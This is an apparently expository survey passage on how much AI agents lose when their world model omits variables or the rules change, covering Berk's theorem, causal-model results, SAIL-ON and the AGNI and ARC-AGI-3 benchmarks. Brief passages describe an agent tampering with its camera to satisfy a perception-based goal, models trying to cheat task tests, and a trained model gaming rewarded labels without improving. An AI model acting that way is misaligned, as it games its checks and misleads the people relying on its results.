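Leaving out a variable merges states that differ only in that variable. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, worked out how much this can cost over a long task. They score each action in each state by the total discounted reward the agent gets if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Suppose that whenever the model merges two states, the scores for every action differ by at most ε. The best policy in the merged model then loses at most

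2ε / (1−γ)²

when the agent uses it in the real environment. Here γ is the discount factor and rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in the simulation lemma.

With ε = 0.001, this limit is 2 percent of the most an agent can earn at γ = 0.9 and 20 percent at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999 it is 200 percent, so it no longer limits the loss. When ε is zero, the loss is zero however long the task is, which is why the parcel robot could ignore the screen in the lobby.

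The theorem's limit on loss is too high to be useful for the icy bridge. With the driver's payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the short cut scores 1 without ice and 0 with it. So ε is 1, and the limit is at least twice the maximum possible loss.

Scores of this kind are hard to check, because computing them means solving the full task, and the point of merging states was to avoid that. Abel and colleagues also consider merging states whose immediate rewards and transition probabilities are within ε of each other, which is easier to check. The guarantee is then much weaker:

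2ε(1 + γ(N−1)) / (1−γ)³,

where N is the number of states. For 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 18 times the most an agent can earn. Tiny differences in the chance of reaching each of 100 states can add up to a large one. Both versions are useful to a designer who knows the full list of states and wants to shorten it. Neither can put a limit on the cost of a variable that the designer has never thought of.

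### Learning the least wrong model

An agent that can't represent the truth may still learn from data, and statisticians know where that learning leads. Suppose P is the true distribution of outcomes and Q is the distribution that a model predicts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly Q fits P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives the modern statement of a theorem by Robert Berk: if an agent learns by Bayes' rule from data that its own actions don't affect, its beliefs concentrate on the models in its class with the smallest divergence. When the class leaves out the truth, the agent becomes more and more confident in the least wrong model. As Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model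 is Incorrect*, points out, there may be several such models, and beliefs may never settle among them.

The least wrong model can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the driver still has no variable for ice and considers only two rates of bad crossings, 1 percent and 20 percent, which the driver initially thinks are equally likely. The true rate is 6 percent. The driver reads a log of 500 crossings, of which 30 went badly. Each bad crossing multiplies the odds in favor of 20 percent by 20, and each good one multiplies the odds in favor of 1 percent by about 1.24. The 470 good crossings outweigh the 30 bad ones, and the driver ends up about 29,000 to 1 in favor of 1 percent.

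The driver takes the short cut because, at a rate of 1 percent, it would be worth 0.9 on average. Its true average value is 0.4, which is less than the safe road's. The model with the worse fit would have led to the right choice. Bayes' rule weights models by how accurately they predict the log and ignores how much harm each error does. A longer log would make the driver more certain without correcting the choice.

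A richer class of models helps only if it contains a model close to the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters, such as regression curves with no fixed formula. If the truth lies outside the class, beliefs still concentrate around the closest model in it, even though that model is wrong.

Berk's theorem assumes that the learner only observes the data. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the idea to agents whose actions affect the data they learn from. In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent, so a good one tends to be followed by a worse one, and a bad one by a better one. The instructor's model does not account for luck in the first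 performance, so the instructor attributes the change to the praise or criticism.

Suppose the instructor begins by praising above-average performances and criticising the rest. Praise then appears to lower the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations, and criticism appears to raise it by the same amount. The instructor starts to criticise some good performances too, even though unfair criticism damages the instructor's reputation. If the damage is twice the amount by which the performance beat the average, beliefs and behaviour settle when the instructor criticises about 81 percent of performances instead of half. The instructor keeps getting data on both responses, but the data fit the mistaken belief that praise hurts performance and criticism improves it. The instructor could discover that neither has any effect by praising and criticising at random, but sees no reason to try that.

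Economists have studied the same problem in firms, such as one that estimates demand for its product but leaves out its competitors' prices. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, proved that such an agent's beliefs eventually follow the best fit to the mix of actions it has taken so far. Because those beliefs also change its actions, its behaviour may never settle. In some of their examples the agent switches between actions forever, and in a few the share of time it spends on each action never stabilises either.

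### What an agent must know to cope with change

So far the hidden condition has occurred at a steady rate. If someone can change that rate, an agent needs more than a good average. Richens and Everitt (2024) addressed this case in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proving that adaptable agents must have learned a causal model.

The changes in the theorem are interventions on single variables, such as fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a set amount, and random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so judging their risks requires already knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

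The icy bridge illustrates the proof. Suppose a driver can't see ice on the bridge before crossing but knows that it forms naturally on 1 percent of days. As a test, someone deliberately ices the bridge on a fraction m of days and tells the driver m. A competent driver switches to the safe road when the total chance of ice reaches 5 percent, which happens when m is about 4 percent. An observer who knows the payoffs and sees the driver switch at that point can work out that the natural rate is 1 percent. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole network of causes, including variables the agent never observes directly.

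For almost all tasks, the best responses to all these changes determine every causal link and probability among the variables that affect the payoff. If the agent's responses are slightly worse than the best ones, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and some weak links may be impossible to detect. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose nearly optimal actions after any of the changes.

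This is the closest thing to a theorem on the harm of omitting a variable. If a variable substantially influences the payoff and the agent's model omits it, the agent will respond badly to at least one change. A driver with no concept of ice can't use the announcement about m at all. Refitting the average would eventually help, but only after bad crossings, and the theorem is about agents that must respond well immediately.

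However, the theorem requires an agent to withstand changes to every variable in the environment, and hardly any real agent has to do that. Richens and Everitt expect that agents facing fewer kinds of change need only part of the causal model. They also limited their proof to tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as diagnosis. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that restriction, so the result also covers agents such as a factory robot that moves around and handles tools.

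A more basic limit is that the theorem keeps the set of variables fixed. Richens and Everitt say that changing this set is not naturally an intervention. An agent could therefore pass every test in the theorem and still have no way to represent a new disease.

### Good predictions and a lost goal

The driver's model predicts badly because its vocabulary is too limited. A rich enough vocabulary can describe almost anything, though sometimes in unintended ways. A thought experiment about an agent called AIXI-atomic explores how such descriptions affect the agent's goal.

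Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and acts to maximise its reward. If its designers wanted it to make diamonds instead, they could define a diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. But AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and there is no general way to look inside such a program and count the diamonds.

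The designers therefore restrict the agent to hypotheses they can read. Every hypothesis must describe a universe of classical atoms and include a fixed rule for predicting what the agent's camera would show. Carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours are easy to count in such a universe, so the designers write the goal in those terms and switch the agent on.

The real universe follows quantum mechanics, which no simple arrangement of classical atoms reproduces, so the agent's simple hypotheses fail once it sees the results of quantum experiments. But classical atoms can form a computer, and a computer can simulate quantum physics. The simplest remaining hypothesis that predicts the observations very well is that the agent's camera is connected to an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that is simulating a quantum world.

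But according to the agent's model, the diamonds around it are only patterns inside a simulation and contain no real atoms, so they don't count toward its goal. The agent will instead try to increase the number of diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the giant computer. Nobody can say how it would try to do that, but we have no reason to expect it to produce diamonds.

How much capability an agent loses by having a fixed ontology therefore depends on how success is measured. It loses almost nothing if its task is to predict the camera's output, but it may lose everything it could have achieved if its task is to make diamonds, and a test of its predictions would not reveal the problem.

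The thought experiment assumes unlimited computing power. A real machine could not simulate quantum physics one classical atom at a time, so it would probably end up with a crude model and poor predictions, as Berk's theorem suggests. Somebody might then notice the problem. The thought experiment shows that a vocabulary can be rich enough for every prediction and still be the wrong one for specifying a goal, but it is weaker evidence about how any particular system would fail.

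Designers could instead define the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, because its inputs stay the same when its ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent whose goal concerns only its inputs may tamper with the equipment that produces them. For example, an agent with the goal of seeing diamonds could put a picture of one in front of its camera. Alternatively, the agent could ask its programmers what counts as a diamond in the new physics, but it won't find any programmers if its definition of a programmer also refers to classical atoms.

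### A world bigger than the agent

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave the name "big world hypothesis" to the idea that the world is much bigger than any agent in it, so a designer cannot list everything in advance. An agent may then be unable to store the best fixed solution, in which case it does better to keep adjusting an approximate one.

A courier who could remember the streets of only one district would have to learn new streets and forget old ones whenever deliveries moved to another district, even though the city never changed. If the courier stopped learning, they would be lost outside one district.

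Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) express this mathematically in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*. They define an agent's capacity as the most information about its past that it can hold at any time, and its error as the average gap between its predictions and the best predictions possible from its full history. They split this error into a part due to useful information the agent has lost and a part due to useful information it saw but never took in. If new observations always contain something useful about the future that the agent doesn't already hold, an agent that stops learning must have the second kind of error.

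They also propose testing whether a world is big by how fast an agent's error falls as its capacity grows. In many classical statistical problems, error falls exponentially, so a moderately large agent can learn nearly everything. In a big world, error falls only as a power of capacity. In the simplest case, an agent of any size needs ten times the capacity to cut its error to a tenth.

In this argument, an agent "stops learning" when its entire memory stays the same from some moment on, so it can't even record where it is. An agent under a full freeze and a language model with frozen weights both still take in new information, so the result doesn't show that either must fail. Kumar and colleagues also note that in some worlds new information never stops arriving, but an agent with limited memory gains nothing by storing it because the old information is just as useful.

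Most of this work sets the agent's capacity by hand. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, derive the limit from the agent's place in the world instead. They model the world as an endless computation, like Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules update the cells of an infinite grid. An agent is a finite part of that computation, so it has finitely many internal states, and some patterns of behaviour will always be beyond it.

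Lewandowski and colleagues then define a goal called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that is complex but that the agent can predict from its own past. Their practical version measures how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, compared with a copy that stops learning. They prove that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning, which follows almost directly from the definition because an agent that has stopped learning scores zero. The theorem is not evidence that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as keeping a boiler at a set temperature, has to keep learning. They describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as speculative.

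Their experiment suggests that an agent that is free to revise its model may not be able to keep revising it well. They trained networks to maximise interactivity, with each network observing only its own actions. Standard deep nonlinear networks soon lost the ability to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained it and did better as they got larger.

Another response to a big world is to leave parts of the model blank. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is often unrealistic to assume that an agent's list of models includes the true one, especially outside games and simulations. Its models allow a range of probabilities for each action, and the agent prepares for the worst case in that range. A driver who has no variable for ice, and knows only that the short cut goes badly between 0 and 20 percent of the time, would take the safe road.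 If the true rate is 1 percent, this driver loses 0.495 a day compared with one who sees the ice, far more than the 0.095 lost by taking the short cut. But the loss can never exceed 0.5, even if the true rate falls outside the range, whereas the driver in the table lost 4.75 under a full freeze.

### How to add a state

If an agent discovers a possibility that was missing from its list, it has to decide how likely that possibility is, which Bayes' rule can't determine. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, the old possibilities give up probability in proportion to what they had, so the ratios between them stay the same.

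For example, a doctor assigns probabilities of 0.6 to a cold, 0.3 to flu and 0.1 to an allergy as the cause of a patient's cough. The doctor then hears of a new virus and gives it a probability of 0.2. The other probabilities shrink by a fifth, to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, so a cold is still twice as likely as flu. If the doctor later rules out the virus, Bayes' rule restores the original probabilities.

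The rule seems sensible when the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued that rationality does not always require it, because a new idea can change how an agent should interpret old evidence. Suppose the doctor considers a cold and flu equally likely before a test that comes out positive in 90 percent of flu cases and 10 percent of colds. A positive result makes flu nine times as likely as a cold. Then it occurs to the doctor that cough syrup might trigger the test. If half of all patients take the syrup and it always triggers a positive result, the chance of a positive result is 95 percent with flu and 55 percent with a cold. Flu is now less than twice as likely as a cold, so the doctor should not keep the old ratio.

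A defender of the rule can reply that the doctor thought of the syrup and learned how it affects the test at the same time, and that the rule would apply only to thinking of the syrup. But the doctor had no earlier beliefs about syrup to start from when learning its effect, and Steele and Stefánsson argue that in such cases there is no clear boundary between old beliefs and new ones.

Huttegger (2017), in *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds*, takes a more modest approach to the large worlds that troubled Savage. He argues that an agent with an incomplete description of the world can still apply Bayesian methods to the information it has, but he accepts that a method that is rational within that description may not be rational in the wider world.

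Reverse Bayesianism also doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and the decision may depend on that. For example, the rule allows a driver who has just learned that bridges can ice over to put the chance of ice at either 4 or 6 percent, but the driver should take the shortcut if it is 4 percent and the safe road if it is 6 percent.

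## Experiments that change the rules after an agent has been trained

Nobody can calculate the harm from a variable they have never thought of, but an experimenter can pick something that an agent's designers left out and measure what happens when it starts to matter. The experimenter trains an agent, or writes its strategy by hand, and records its performance. The environment then changes without warning, and the experimenter measures performance again just after the change and once more when the agent has had time to adapt. A second agent that cannot adapt goes through the same sequence, and its results show how much the change harms an agent that carries on as before.

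DARPA's SAIL-ON programme turned this design into a standard procedure. Until then, the people who tested an agent had often built it too, so they knew in advance what would change. SAIL-ON had ten teams build agents and six other teams invent the changes, with a firewall between the two groups. According to Holder and colleagues, the test domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, the shooting game ViZDoom, and CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Others involved recognizing images or human activities. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle eight types of change in three domains and in a military domain.

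In a trial, the agent plays a series of games, and at some point the rules change and stay changed. The evaluators repeat the trial many times and vary the point of change. One of their scores, reaction performance, compares the adaptive agent after the change with the baseline agent before it:

NRP = P_adaptive,after / P_baseline,before.

The evaluators calculate it over all the games after the change and over the first tenth of them. Task improvement (PTI) is the adaptive agent's share of the two agents' combined performance after the change. The evaluators calculate PTI over all those games, over the first tenth, and over the last tenth.

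Suppose the baseline wins 75 percent of its games before the change and 30 percent after it. The adaptive agent wins 30 percent in the first tenth of the games after the change, 70 percent in the last tenth and 60 percent overall. Its reaction performance is 0.4 in the first tenth and 0.8 overall, and its task improvement rises from 0.5 in the first tenth to 0.7 in the last. The agent did no better than the baseline just after the rules changed, but it learned to win more often under the new rules.

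An agent that never adapted and won 60 percent of its games throughout would get the same overall scores. Only comparing early games with late ones separates the two cases.

### Eight types of change

SAIL-ON's evaluators sorted changes into eight types. Holder and colleagues illustrate them with chess, though chess is not among the test domains they list. The last column below, which is not part of their scheme, gives what a program written for standard chess would need to represent the new game.

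| Type | Chess example | What a standard program would need |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | New squares |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | Nothing |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | Nothing |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | A different starting position |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes one of the captor's own | A different rule for captures |
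| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square | A new rule and a count of turns |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type | A new goal and a record of captures |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | A new rule, a record of captures and a timer |

The types describe what has changed in the world, not what the agent has to do about it. A program that searches through possible moves can handle the swapped rooks and bishops as soon as it reads the board. Even with a fixed set of variables, it could in principle learn the new capture rule, because that rule links pieces and squares it already represents. The sliding pieces are harder because their timing depends on the number of turns played, so the slides would look random to a program that doesn't count turns.

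The same change can require a new variable in one agent and nothing in another, which may be partly why its difficulty is so hard to predict.

### What SAIL-ON found

Several teams built agents that could edit their own explicit models of the world. In a Minecraft-like world called PolyCraft, one agent planned its actions, treated a failed expectation as a sign that something had changed, and then used both planning and trial-and-error learning to recover. Another agent, Coltrane, played Monopoly and ViZDoom. It searched for the smallest change to its model of the game that would account for what it had seen. If passing Go in Monopoly started to pay $400 instead of $200, it would only need to change one number in the model.

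Holder and colleagues report that recovery did not directly depend on detecting the change accurately. An agent that makes a new plan from its current position can recover without detecting that the rules have changed. Agents also had to describe the change in terms of the eight types, but this ability did not significantly help them adapt. The label "interaction", for example, doesn't specify which interaction it is or what the agent should do next.

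Whether the agent could act mattered a good deal. An agent playing Monopoly can investigate the new rules by trying something and seeing the result, while a program that labels images depends on someone to supply labels for the unfamiliar ones.

In 2024, Pinto and colleagues changed the physics in an Angry Birds simulator and found that people adapted better than every agent they tested. Those agents predate the current language models.

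An agent that is ready to adapt may also react to a change that has not happened. SAIL-ON used a strict standard, counting a trial as correctly detected only if the agent raised no alarm before the real change. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in each game, and the change comes after 100 games, it will raise at least one false alarm in 63 percent of trials. To bring that down to about 10 percent, it would need a rate of one false alarm in a thousand games.

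The programme's detection scores count false alarms but don't measure how much they hurt performance, and the two performance scores leave out everything the adaptive agent does before the change. Suppose an agent raises a false alarm in 1 percent of games, and each one lowers its chance of winning by 20 percentage points for ten games, until it restores its old model. It then loses two wins per false alarm, or 20 wins per thousand games. Suppose also that adapting to a real change raises its chance of winning by 30 points for 100 games, after which its designers would have updated it anyway. That adds 30 wins. The ability to revise its model therefore increases the agent's total wins only if the rules change more than once every 1,500 games on average. If the rules never change, this agent's capability cost of freezing is negative, so its owner should freeze it.

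### Strategies that never change

*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) describes a simpler experiment without adaptation, which took 30 fixed strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma and changed the payoffs in 20 ways. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the original version, both get 6 if both cooperate (R) and 1 if both defect (P). If only one defects, the defector gets 10 (T) and the cooperator gets 0 (S). Every pair of strategies played 100 rounds, and each strategy's score was its success relative to its opponent, so the two scores always added up to 1.

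Multiplying every payoff by 10 or 100 made almost no difference, and neither did an irregular change that raised T to 1,000 but kept the four payoffs in the same order. The seven changes that had a large effect were the only ones that made S greater than T, so that a lone cooperator earned more than a lone defector. The four changes that Kejriwal and colleagues describe as moderate all set S equal to T.

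The reason is in the scoring. When both players make the same choice they get the same payoff, so only the rounds in which they differ can put one ahead. Over a match between A and B, the gap in their totals is

total_A − total_B = (T − S) × (D_A − D_B),

where D_A is the number of rounds in which A alone defected and D_B the number in which B alone did. R and P drop out. A strategy that ignores the payoffs makes the same moves as before, so if S becomes greater than T, every winner turns into a loser. If S equals T, every match is a tie. A score of 0.7 would move to 0.3 in the first case and to 0.5 in the second, which is half as far.

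This also explains why the score of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's previous move, hardly changed. It can never finish ahead of its opponent, or behind by more than one unreturned defection, so its matches are close to ties whatever the payoffs are. By contrast, the scores of the strategies that always cooperate or always defect ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65 across the changes. In all, 27 of the 30 strategies shifted significantly at the 99 percent level.

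But a relative score can miss large losses. In one of the 20 changes, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 6. Two players who always cooperate now get 1 a round when they could get 6, but their relative score is still a tie. In another, both players get 20,000 if their choices differ and 60 if they match, so two players who always match each miss out on 19,940 a round. The choice of strategy therefore still affects the payoff, though Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that it doesn't because every strategy scored 0.5. The experiment is good evidence about who beats whom after a change, but it can't be used to estimate how much a fixed strategy loses compared with one that adapts.

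The same study tested ten poker strategies under five rule changes. Each pair of players played 1,000 hands, and the score was the share of the cash. Two of the rule changes had a noticeable effect. Making players exchange hands before the cards were shown changed the average score by about 0.09, and allowing only all-in bets or folding after the first three shared cards changed it by about 0.07. Shuffling the ranking of hands, shuffling the values of the cards and playing with only tens and above had little effect.

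A new ranking of hands would barely change how several of the ten poker strategies play, because they call or raise almost regardless of their cards. The strategies were also weak. One of the two most elaborate kept only 24 percent of the cash against an opponent that acted at random, and the random player had the highest average score after the changes. The results therefore give little idea of what would happen to a strong poker program, which relies far more heavily on the exact rules.

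### Language-model agents in altered software

The most detailed experiment of this kind on current AI agents has them carry out tasks by typing commands at a computer's command line. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built a system called AGNI that takes an ordinary task and alters the computer so that the usual solution stops working, while keeping the instruction and the automatic test of success the same.

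AGNI begins with eight attempts at the task by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If at least one succeeds, a model lists the assumptions behind the attempts, such as that a certain folder is writable or that a program behaves in the standard way. It then proposes changes that would each break one of these assumptions by altering what the agent observes, which tools it has, what the system permits or how the system responds. The model builds the altered computer and writes a new reference solution for it. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the new solution passes and the original one fails. Finally, GPT-5.5 makes eight attempts at the altered task. AGNI discards the task unless at least one attempt succeeds, every success involves real adaptation, and GPT-5.5 never tries to cheat the test.

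Singh and colleagues selected 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three benchmarks and gave seven models five attempts at each. These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded, before and after the change:

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
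| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Success rates fell by an average of 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points. These figures can understate the effect on models that rarely succeed, because they have few points to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost 14.3 points, two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.5 lost 9.1 points, a tenth of its successes. Performance on the original tasks was also a poor predictor of how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by five points on the original Endless Terminals tasks but trailed it by twelve on the altered ones.

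These falls are best read as the loss from a change already known to defeat the usual approach but possible to overcome, not the loss from an average change to a computer. AGNI discards every change that leaves the original solution working, which presumably includes most changes to a computer. It also discards changes that GPT-5.5 never overcame in eight attempts, which removes some of the most damaging cases and makes GPT-5.5 in particular look better. Most of the changes were at least realistic in the judgment of GPT-5.5, which rated 72 percent of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility.

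In a further test, Singh and colleagues used the instructions to tell the models exactly what had changed, but not how to deal with it. On Endless Terminals, this recovered 71.7 percent of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 percent for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed, rather than from the altered tasks being harder. The rest remained when the models knew about the change but still had to find a way around it.

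### Where the agents went wrong

In most failed attempts, the agents had encountered the change. In one altered task, the agent has to count the lines in some log files that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The files look normal, but they use the text encoding UTF-16, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini questioned the zero counts, inspected the bytes, identified the encoding and got the right answer. In another, the generally stronger GPT-5.5 also questioned the counts, but it repeated the search and reported that the words did not occur.

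GPT-5.5 has the concept of a text encoding, but it mistakenly kept an assumption about the encoding when the evidence pointed to a problem. Most of AGNI's changes seem to be like this. They involve permissions, settings, file formats and faulty scripts, which a model trained on large amounts of text about software can represent. The experiment therefore measures how well agents revise the values of variables they already have, whereas the thermostat's problem is that it has no variable for a window.

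Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label each step of the attempts at altered Endless Terminals tasks. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized a problem at similar rates, in 80.6 and 80.0 percent of attempts. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5 percent and found a working alternative in 77.5 percent, while Grok-4.20 identified the cause in 55.3 percent and found a working alternative in 47.1 percent. In 40.7 percent of its attempts, Grok-4.20 also repeated an approach that had already failed, compared with 9.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

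GPT-OSS-120B completed the task 64 percent of the time when it changed its approach after a correct diagnosis, and 22 percent of the time when it did so without one. This is a correlation, and some changes to the environment may be easier both to diagnose and to overcome. The result also seems to conflict with SAIL-ON, where describing the change did little to help agents adapt. But SAIL-ON's agents had to place the change in a general scheme, while a diagnosis in Singh's sense has to be specific enough to suggest a fix, such as "these files are in UTF-16".

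More reasoning helped some models. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate on altered tasks rose from 41.5 to 61.9 percent, and the gap between its success rates on the original and altered tasks narrowed from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best on altered tasks at medium effort and slightly worse at high effort.

### Training on changed tasks

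Designers could expose an agent to many changes during training. Singh and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model. They first trained it by reinforcement learning on 8,000 ordinary tasks, with a reward for each task completed. Its success rate rose from 36.3 to 56.9 percent on the original Endless Terminals test tasks but only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent on the altered ones, so the gap between the two widened.

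They then replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half. With the same amount of training, success on altered test tasks reached 29.5 percent, and success on the originals rose slightly to 59.8 percent. When the model also had to label each command's purpose as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, success rose to 37.9 percent on the altered tasks and 64.3 percent on the originals.

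Rewarding the labels was less successful. In one version, the model earned extra credit if, after a failure, it marked a step as diagnosis or revision and then tried a new fix. It diagnosed or revised soon after 88.2 percent of failures, up from 31.5 percent, but it did not adapt better. The share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0 to 41.2 percent, and it completed only 25.1 percent of altered tasks, fewer than without the extra credit.

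Training on changes helped, but AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing, so the kinds of surprise were probably similar even though the tasks differed. On TB-Lite, a separate source of tasks, success after a change was 2.7 percent with ordinary training and 5.0 percent with training on altered tasks. The rate nearly doubled but remained very low, which suggests that such training gives a small model only limited general adaptability.

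### Games without instructions

SAIL-ON and AGNI both start from a situation that the agent knows. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the agent starts without that knowledge. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of available inputs. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that nobody tells the agent what the objects are, what the inputs do, or what counts as finishing a level. It has to work out the game's variables, the rules that link them and the goal. Later levels keep the basic mechanics but add new objects and constraints, according to *VISTA* (2026), so a model of the game that was good enough for the first level may need revision by the fourth.

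The score depends on efficiency. At launch, an AI's score for each completed level was the number of actions a good first-time human player needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared and capped at 1. An AI that took 100 actions where the human took 10 got 1 percent for that level. Human players had solved all 135 games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.37 percent.

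The same article describes a test in which people supplied the model of the game. With software hand-made for one known game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game. With the same kind of help, it scored zero on an unfamiliar game. The designers had in effect written an ontology that was nearly sufficient for the first game but useless for the second.

In the spring of 2026, models often identified details without combining them into a working account of the game's rules. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarizes the foundation's analysis of 160 attempts. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it to reproduce a picture. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one input rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never connected the two. Models also mistook new games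 for old ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about matching keys for Breakout, the arcade game with a paddle and bricks, and acted on the wrong rules.

Half a year later the benchmark was close to solved. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in one that preserved its reasoning between moves. The model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play, which amounts to building a new ontology for every game. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, again with its reasoning preserved.

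The two set-ups are nearly the twins that the definition of capability cost requires. They use the same weights and games, but differ in how much of its earlier reasoning the model can keep. At "high" reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with its reasoning preserved, a difference of 45 points. This difference doesn't measure the capability cost of a full freeze, because the standard set-up still lets the model keep notes of its own choosing. The preserved reasoning also contains plans and unfinished calculations, not just a model of the game. Still, the result is strong evidence that an agent in games like these loses a great deal if it can't keep a model it has built while playing.

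It is less clear how new the games still were by the summer, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on a private set of puzzle games called Witness, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before moving. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar puzzles, though the test cannot show what Anthropic used. Visual perception also accounts for some of the early gap between people and machines. When *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the games as short strings of text, which only roughly matched the originals, people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps.

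### Experimenters choose the changes

These experiments are valuable because they isolate the effect of a change. In AGNI, the goal, the test and the agent stay the same when the computer is altered, so the fall in performance beyond chance variation between attempts must come from that alteration.

These experiments measure the loss when a change occurs, but a designer also needs to know how often such changes happen. GPT-5.5 lost 22.5 points on the altered Endless Terminals tasks. If such changes occur in one task out of 50, the average loss is less than half a point, and freezing the agent's assumptions would hardly matter. If they occur in half of all tasks, the average loss is about 11 points. The experiments can't show which rate is closer to that of a given workplace, because the experimenters decide how often a change occurs.

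The experimenters also decide what kind of change it is. Each of AGNI's altered tasks contains one change, has a known solution, and ends within 32 turns. Singh and colleagues say their results do not extend to several changes at once, very long tasks, or open-ended use. SAIL-ON's firewall kept the changes secret from the people who built the agents, but the evaluators still had to think of every change and program it into a simulator. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that the truly open tasks are the ones nobody has considered yet.

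## Performance records where the rules are fixed: games, proofs and mathematical optimization

In chess, Go and formal mathematics, the rules do not change without warning. An agent can work for years with the same variables and the same links between them, so its record shows how well it can perform with a complete and stable ontology.

### Searching with the exact rules

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no advice on strategy. The rules serve as its world model because, for any position and legal move, they determine the next position exactly.

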